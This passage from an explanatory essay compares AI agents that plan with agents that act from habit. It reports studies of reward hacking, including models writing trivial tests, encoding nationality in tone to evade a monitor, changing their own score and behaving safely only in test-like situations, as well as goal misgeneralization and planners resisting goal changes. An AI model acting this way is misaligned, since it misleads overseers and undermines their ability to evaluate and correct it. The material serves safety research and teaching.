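| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 135 | 0.04 |

In the heavy-tailed case, comparing a thousand times as many plans makes the chosen plan worse, while its score rises almost tenfold.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two *reward models*, networks that developers train to predict how people would rate a language model's responses. The scores mostly appeared to have light tails, which suggests that the errors do too, but they couldn't search all possible texts for extreme scores. They also think real errors depend on the true value, which can undo the benefit of light tails. In one of their examples, the scores are exact for unusually good or bad plans and noisy for ordinary ones, so almost all the highest scores go to ordinary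 plans.

### Searching without a learned policy

MuZero's tree search normally relies on a *policy prior*, the network's first guess at which actions are promising. In one experiment, Hamrick and colleagues replaced this search with a *breadth-first search*, which ignores the prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. The agent then took the action with the highest estimated value.

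Any amount of this search sharply reduced performance. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each of the agent's five possible actions once and compare the results. An agent that did this performed much worse than one that followed the network's first guess. The same thing happened when the experimenters gave the agent a perfect simulator, so wrong predictions of an action's results can't have been the main cause.

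With a perfect simulator, the main remaining source of error is the value function. The network learned it mostly from situations that its own policy led to, so it had little training on the results of actions the policy seldom takes. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that its value estimates for those results contain larger errors and that breadth-first search exposes the agent to them, though they didn't measure the errors directly. Their breadth-first search also kept the highest value found along each branch, which would favour overestimates, whereas MuZero's usual search takes an average. The missing prior may therefore not explain the whole collapse.

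MuZero's usual search chooses which action to explore next by adding a bonus to each action's estimated value. Simplified slightly, the action's total is

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far on a scale from 0 to 1, $\pi(a)$ is the prior probability of the action, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $n(a)$ is how many of them tried this action, and $c$ is a little over 1. An untried action starts with a value of 0, so it depends entirely on its bonus. Suppose the network gives one action a prior of 90% and another 1%, and the first has an average value of 0.6. The search will run more than 2,000 simulations before it tries the second action even once. If the network would have badly overrated the result of that action, a search of 50 simulations never finds out.

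The agent also tends to choose the action that the search tried most often, so one inflated value affects the choice less than it would if the agent chose the action with the highest value.

With this protection, the search may never try an unlikely action that is actually the best one. The protection also weakens as the search gets longer. Hamrick and colleagues note that with unlimited simulations, a tree search restricted to a fixed depth reaches the same answer as breadth-first search. On unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, the score of an agent with both the prior and a perfect simulator began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

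### Should an agent aim for a good evaluation?

The overestimates in these examples are accidental, since the planner gains nothing from them. In 2022, Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies and power described in the previous section, argued that some proposed designs would give an agent a reason to look for overestimates. In such a design, one part of the system proposes plans and another part, the grader, evaluates them. The proposer aims only to get a high grade.

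Suppose one part of an agent, the proposer, suggests plans, and another part, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. A plan may get a high grade because it would produce diamonds, or because it confuses the grader or shows it convincing pictures of diamonds. If the proposer optimizes only for the grade, it chooses whichever plan gets the highest, and as it becomes more capable it finds more ways to fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent proposer. He added that making the goal simpler doesn't help, because the weakness is in the grading.

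He compared two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. Then the first child notices that his mother's ratings depend partly on things unrelated to his work, and starts to use them. The second child has no reason to, because fooling his mother wouldn't get any work done.

Turner wasn't objecting to evaluation in general. People often think of a few plans and choose the one that seems best, without trying to find the plan that would most impress them. He also argued that an agent that wants diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking would avoid lines of thought it expects to mislead it.

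Critics replied that any capable agent has to choose its plans somehow, and that any method of choosing them can introduce errors. If developers mistakenly reward an agent for a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to want pictures, which it will then pursue competently without fooling anyone. Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because the process that produced them may aim at the wrong thing. The critics thought that giving an agent the right values would require methods similar to those needed to build a reliable grader.

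Turner answered that values needn't be perfect. Two students may care about slightly different things, such as grades and learning, and both do well at school. He considered a slightly wrong grader more dangerous because the proposer searches for the grader's mistakes.

Both sides relied on thought experiments, but the arithmetic above supports part of each position. An agent that picks the best of 100 plans will overrate its choice regardless of what it wants. If it wants the real outcome, it has a reason to check surprisingly high scores and mark them down, whereas an agent that wants only the score would defeat its own goal by doing so. This difference favours Turner's design when the agent's values are close to the intended ones. If those values are badly wrong, checking scores only makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong outcome.

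### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also limit which plans training encourages. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. It is especially hard to notice when it takes several steps, because an early step can make a later evaluation less reliable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to stop training from encouraging this multi-step reward hacking.

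Instead of giving an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, MONA gives it credit only for

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to.

For example, suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward for passing its own tests. The overseer can tell whether each test is correct but not whether the tests cover enough cases, so it gives thorough and trivial tests the same reward, 0.09. The program then earns 0.6 on average with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, which total 1.09 rather than 0.69. MONA rewards the test-writing step only with the overseer's 0.09, so the agent has no reason to start writing trivial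 tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice what is wrong with them.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model given ordinary training learned to write overly simple tests. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at such problems and the experimenters had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

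In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone in its decisions. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and did about as well as possible without using nationality.

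The monitor had less effect than it might seem. In one run, the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw this. An agent could therefore block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Agents that took more future steps into account in training were more likely to learn this trick, while those trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended. When the experimenters made the overseer's judgements less accurate, agents had to take more future steps into account to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate judgements, some training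 settings produced good performance without the trick.

A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents trained in the ordinary way never settled into the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

### What MONA gives up

MONA can't teach an agent a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it little approval. An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well the overseer would finish the task after each action, the agent does at least as well as the overseer would. But an agent trained the ordinary way will usually earn more of the measured reward, so MONA sacrifices real performance where that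 reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks limited.

In the loan task, the experimenters tried to recover some of this performance by letting the overseer see results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to it.

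MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only a single step. The programming agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and any agent may learn to write a misleading argument that wins the overseer's approval. Turner's objection therefore still applies, although the agent has fewer ways to fool the overseer. With ten possible actions per step, an overseer judges ten options at a time, while there are $10^{20}$ possible plans of 20 steps. If one action can be a whole page of text, the number of options per step is enormous too, so developers have to keep steps small enough to evaluate.

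MONA also does not prevent an agent from planning. An agent that already has an unwanted goal may still carry out a long exploit, because MONA only stops training from encouraging such exploits.

### Training selects for errors too

Agents that act from habit can also exploit errors in their evaluation, because training is itself a search. It tries many responses and reinforces those that earn the most reward, including some that earn more than they deserve. The MONA experiments don't show that the language models planned their simple tests or slanted summaries. Training could have reinforced both as habits.

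Developers often try to limit this by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with *KL divergence*, which is large when the trained model often does things that the original would almost never do. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. With the distribution used earlier, about one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. Raising that to one in 100 adds about 15 to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 responses adds the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003. So a model can stay very close to its original behaviour and still get a very high reward without being any more useful. Training may not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together.

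Training can only teach an agent to exploit errors it comes across, and developers can examine the resulting habits before release. A planner keeps comparing new plans while in use, so each decision gives it another chance to find an error that nobody has seen. Correcting the evaluation affects the planner's next decision, as in the two-room example. But the planner then picks whichever plan scores highest under the corrected evaluation, which may still contain an error that developers missed.

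## Harm without planning, and what planning offers safety

A planner may find a harmful plan that nobody has seen before, but an agent can also do harm without comparing any plans if its learned responses suit the wrong goal. To judge how much of the danger comes from planning, we need to know how much harm such responses can do and whether planning would have prevented it.

### Steering towards red ground

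Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, describes an agent that recognises which of several situations it is in and carries out the response stored for it. His example controls a simulated lunar lander and earns reward for touching down on the landing pad. Two flags mark the pad, but in training the pad is also always red, so the agent might learn these rules:

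| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the agent will steer skilfully into the crater. Barnett argues that we can't expect it to correct itself as it learns more about the terrain, because it located the red ground correctly.

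Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimisers, replied that he would describe this as optimisation with an objective that switches from case to case. He also thought that an agent would need optimisation to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain about that. Barnett answered that anyone can invent an objective to fit any behaviour, even a calculator's. He worried that in practice a tool built to find an agent's objective might fail on an agent that doesn't have one.

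Barnett thought such an agent could become very capable by calling subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Finding the route may well involve planning, which makes the agent a weaker example of harm without planning. But the choice of destination would still be a habit, and an auditor who examined only the route finder would find nothing wrong.

### Controllers that go on learning

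Abram Demski had a similar worry about controllers, which steer towards a result without trying out alternatives. Researchers might prove that some training method never produces a network that searches, perhaps because looking up the search's answers in a table takes less computation. The proof would not rule out a dangerous controller, though Demski thought it would still be real progress, since a system that searches could model the world and its own training and plan around both.

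A thermostat poses little threat, so Demski gave the example of recurrent networks that keep improving at a task after developers freeze their parameters. If such a network has learned its own learning procedure, it can adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody trained it to. Suppose a sales agent tries several approaches with each customer and repeats whatever gets a good response. It may settle on falsely claiming that stock is running out, without predicting the claim's effect. But it has to make the claim before it can learn that the claim works, which gives an overseer a chance to notice.

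Other researchers found the evidence for such learning unremarkable, because the agents had tried several options with unknown payoffs and then kept to the best one, as any good policy for that task would. Demski accepted that this was only a small amount of evidence, and that recognising a familiar task differs only in degree from working out an unfamiliar one along the way. The more a network works out for itself, the less its training limits what it will do.

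### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure like the lander's in a trained agent. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

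The agent still collected many coins because they were in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 different levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the first agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Despite their variety, the training levels hadn't taught it to seek the coin, because the coin's position never changed. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

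In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent's value function gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An agent that compared outcomes using that value function would have stopped at the wall or come back, which suggests that this agent wasn't choosing its actions that way. The policy might have planned in some other way, but nobody has shown that it did, and the researchers say that their work doesn't demonstrate a learned optimiser.

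An agent can hoard resources because training rewarded it for collecting them, without working out what they are for. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Although this looks like pursuing resources as an instrumental subgoal, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. A planner with an accurate model of the game would not have tried to pick those up.

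### Exploits that outlast their training

The reward was correct in these games. When a reward contains a loophole, training can reinforce the wrong behaviour directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning in four other games, each with a different loophole. Nobody told the models to exploit the loopholes, but they often learned to.

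| Weakness in the game | What models learned to do |
|---|---|
| The reward for complying depended on the context | Appear safe only in situations that resembled tests |
| An automatic metric stood in for quality | Copy text to raise the score |
| The model could reach the field that held its score | Change the score |
| The model judged its own answers | Claim too often that they were correct |

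The models' ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while they learned these exploits, so a developer who monitored only performance could miss them. Some exploits transferred to other tasks, but in limited ways. Exploits also spread to other models trained on an exploiting model's responses. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement were harder to remove than those learned by imitation.

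The behaviour that changes in tests is easy to mistake for planned deception. A planner might behave well in a test because it expects to be caught, as in the earlier escape example, but a model could behave the same way by following a simple rule to refuse requests that look like tests and comply with the rest. The limited transfer also fits habit better than planning, because a model that understood scoring and planned to raise its score should look for a weakness in each new game. This is only weak evidence, since the model could have looked and failed to find one.

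### Old habits in many copies

A habit is risky when the results of an action change but the cues that trigger it don't, as when the left room went bad in the two-room example. Suppose a hospital machine prepares doses of a liquid medicine. Patients need 50 mg, and the liquid has always contained 10 mg per millilitre, so the machine has learned to dispense 5 ml. Then the supplier doubles the concentration. The machine still dispenses 5 ml, so each patient gets 100 mg.

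Telling the machine about the change won't necessarily help. If its training never linked the strength of the liquid to the volume, it has no response that uses the information, and the hospital has to retrain it or block it. Some habits are more flexible. A machine that had learned to divide 50 by the strength on the label would dispense 2.5 ml without comparing any options. Language models have learned many flexible responses of this kind, so a notice in the instructions often changes what they do, but developers have difficulty knowing in advance which notices will work.

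Software can also repeat a habit far more often than a person can. A pharmacist with the same habit might prepare 40 wrong doses a day, but 300 copies of the machine would prepare 12,000. A second copy is also a poor check on the first, because it would approve every dose the first got wrong. Two people who each miss 2% of errors, independently of each other, would both miss only 0.04%. A simple habit in enough copies can therefore do a lot of damage, even if Hubinger is right that the most serious risks require optimisation.

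### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

In all these examples, the agent makes the same mistake every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how often language models fail this way and how often their mistakes are inconsistent. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the error into *bias*, the part that stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes.

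Their measure for programming tasks is the easiest to follow. If a model's program passes a certain test in a share $p$ of its attempts, then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p\,(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

They call variance as a share of the total error *error-incoherence*. For a single test, it works out to be simply $p$:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
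|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short responses to the same question. The long responses were less consistent but about as accurate.

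Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed as inconsistent or became more so, but that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy the steps of a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

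They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they believe the training rewards fitted these tasks well, and they expect bias to dominate where rewards are badly specified. The attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation, because hundreds of agents pursued the same aim after training that had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour.

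In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this isn't what people usually mean by incoherence. A model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while one that almost never fails could score as very incoherent. RobertM also reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models were no less consistent, and argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from unwanted goals. One of the researchers replied that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The paper originally used "incoherence" by itself, and a later version introduced "error-incoherence".

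The result about length may come from the questions rather than the models. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the way the questions are built can make more of the possible answers look plausible after a long chain of reasoning than after a short one. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the hot mess paper, still expects measured trends of this kind to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

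The measure also doesn't distinguish planners from agents that act from habit. A commenter on RobertM's critique noted that the CoinRun agent would count as highly coherent, since it runs to the right every time. Another pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves may vary a good deal.

Results from Hägele and colleagues suggest that planning might reduce errors from inconsistency more than errors from a wrong goal. They averaged o4-mini's answers over up to 32 attempts and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. They expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect, and noticing a bad step and replanning is one such way. If an agent's error consists of 2 units from a wrong goal and 8 from inconsistency, and planning reduces the 8 to 1, the total falls from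 10 to 3, but the share due to the wrong goal rises from 20% to 67%. The agent then fails less often, but its failures are more likely to come from competently pursuing something its developers didn't want.

### What a planner can do for safety

Planning could have prevented the overdoses. Before dispensing anything, a planning machine would predict the dose each volume delivers and choose the volume that comes closest to 50 mg. Once its model included the new strength, it would reject 5 ml without any patient first receiving the wrong dose. If doctors lowered the target to 40 mg, it would dispense 2 ml next time.

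Engineers can also find out why such a machine chose a volume, provided that its designers have kept the world model separate from the objective. Suppose it dispenses 5 ml of the stronger liquid. If its records contain a predicted dose of 50 mg, the model is out of date. If the predicted dose is 100 mg, the model is right and the fault is in the objective or the comparison. A machine that dispenses the same 5 ml out of habit leaves engineers no prediction to check. A supervisor could also read the planning machine's prediction before it acts and stop it if the plan looks dangerous.

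Yann LeCun has proposed a general agent along these lines, which chooses actions by predicting the state they lead to and how undesirable that state would be. Supporters of the design argue that this gives a clear causal explanation for each action. They admit that the predicted state might be hard to decode, but expect decoding it to be easier than working out a goal from a policy network's activations. Some of the same people consider such an agent dangerous by default, because it calculates which action best serves its objective. They would rely on simulated tests and a supervisor that can switch it off.

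### When the goal is learned and the plan is hidden

Each of these benefits depends on how the planner got its objective. Foreseeing harm is useful only if the objective counts the harm against a plan. A planner that scores plans only by the size of the dose may correctly predict a dangerous reaction with another medicine and go ahead anyway.

A learned objective can also be wrong, as the CoinRun agent's was. As long as the liquid contained 10 mg per millilitre, "deliver 50 mg" and "dispense 5 ml" earned the same reward. If the liquid were stronger, a planner that had learned to aim for 5 ml could predict the overdose perfectly and still choose it.

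Changing a learned goal is harder than changing a number. The Sokoban agent, for example, has no obvious place where an engineer could enter a new goal. MuZero is an intermediate case, because its built-in search relies on reward and value estimates that its network learned for the old goal. The search would keep favouring that goal until training updated those estimates. A planner whose model includes its overseers may treat a change of goal as an obstacle and try to prevent it. An agent that acts from habit may need a lot of retraining, but it won't devise a new way to resist.

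Nobody can inspect a plan hidden in a network's activations without decoding it, and the studies of Sokoban, chess and language networks showed that decoding is difficult. Even LeCun's design assumes that training will keep the world model separate from the part that acts. It also has a component that adjusts the costs from moment to moment, so a record of predictions would be incomplete without the costs that applied at the time.

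A planner can surprise people even when they understand every part of it. Critics of the idea that training favours search illustrated this in 2022 with a well-known puzzle, in which you halve a whole number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 in 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The critics suspected that a simple search could be just as hard to predict, and that among equally capable systems, those that search would be more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. This was an intuition, which they did not support with experiments. CoinRun gives it some support, since the agent's failure was easy to predict once the experimenters had seen it a few times.

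The table separates planners whose designers supplied the model and objective from planners that learned both inside a network.

| Property | Habit | Planner with a separate model and objective | Planner learned inside a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Fails when a familiar cue no longer means what it did in training | Copes as far as its model is accurate | Copes as far as its learned predictions carry over |
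| Obstacles | Stops or repeats itself, unless it learned a response to something similar | Looks for a way round, which may bypass a safeguard | Does the same, within the range of plans it can form |
| Changed goals | Usually needs retraining | Can change at the next decision | Usually needs retraining, even though it plans |
| Errors in evaluation | Repeats the ones that training reinforced | Can find new ones at every decision and tends to pick overestimated plans | Can do both |
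| Inspection | Tests show what it does but not why | Engineers can read its predictions and scores, though they may not foresee its plans | Engineers need probes and interventions, which can miss the plan |
| Correction | Needs retraining or blocking, but doesn't plan to resist | Engineers can edit the model or objective, unless it foresees this and acts to prevent it | Needs retraining, and might also act to prevent it |
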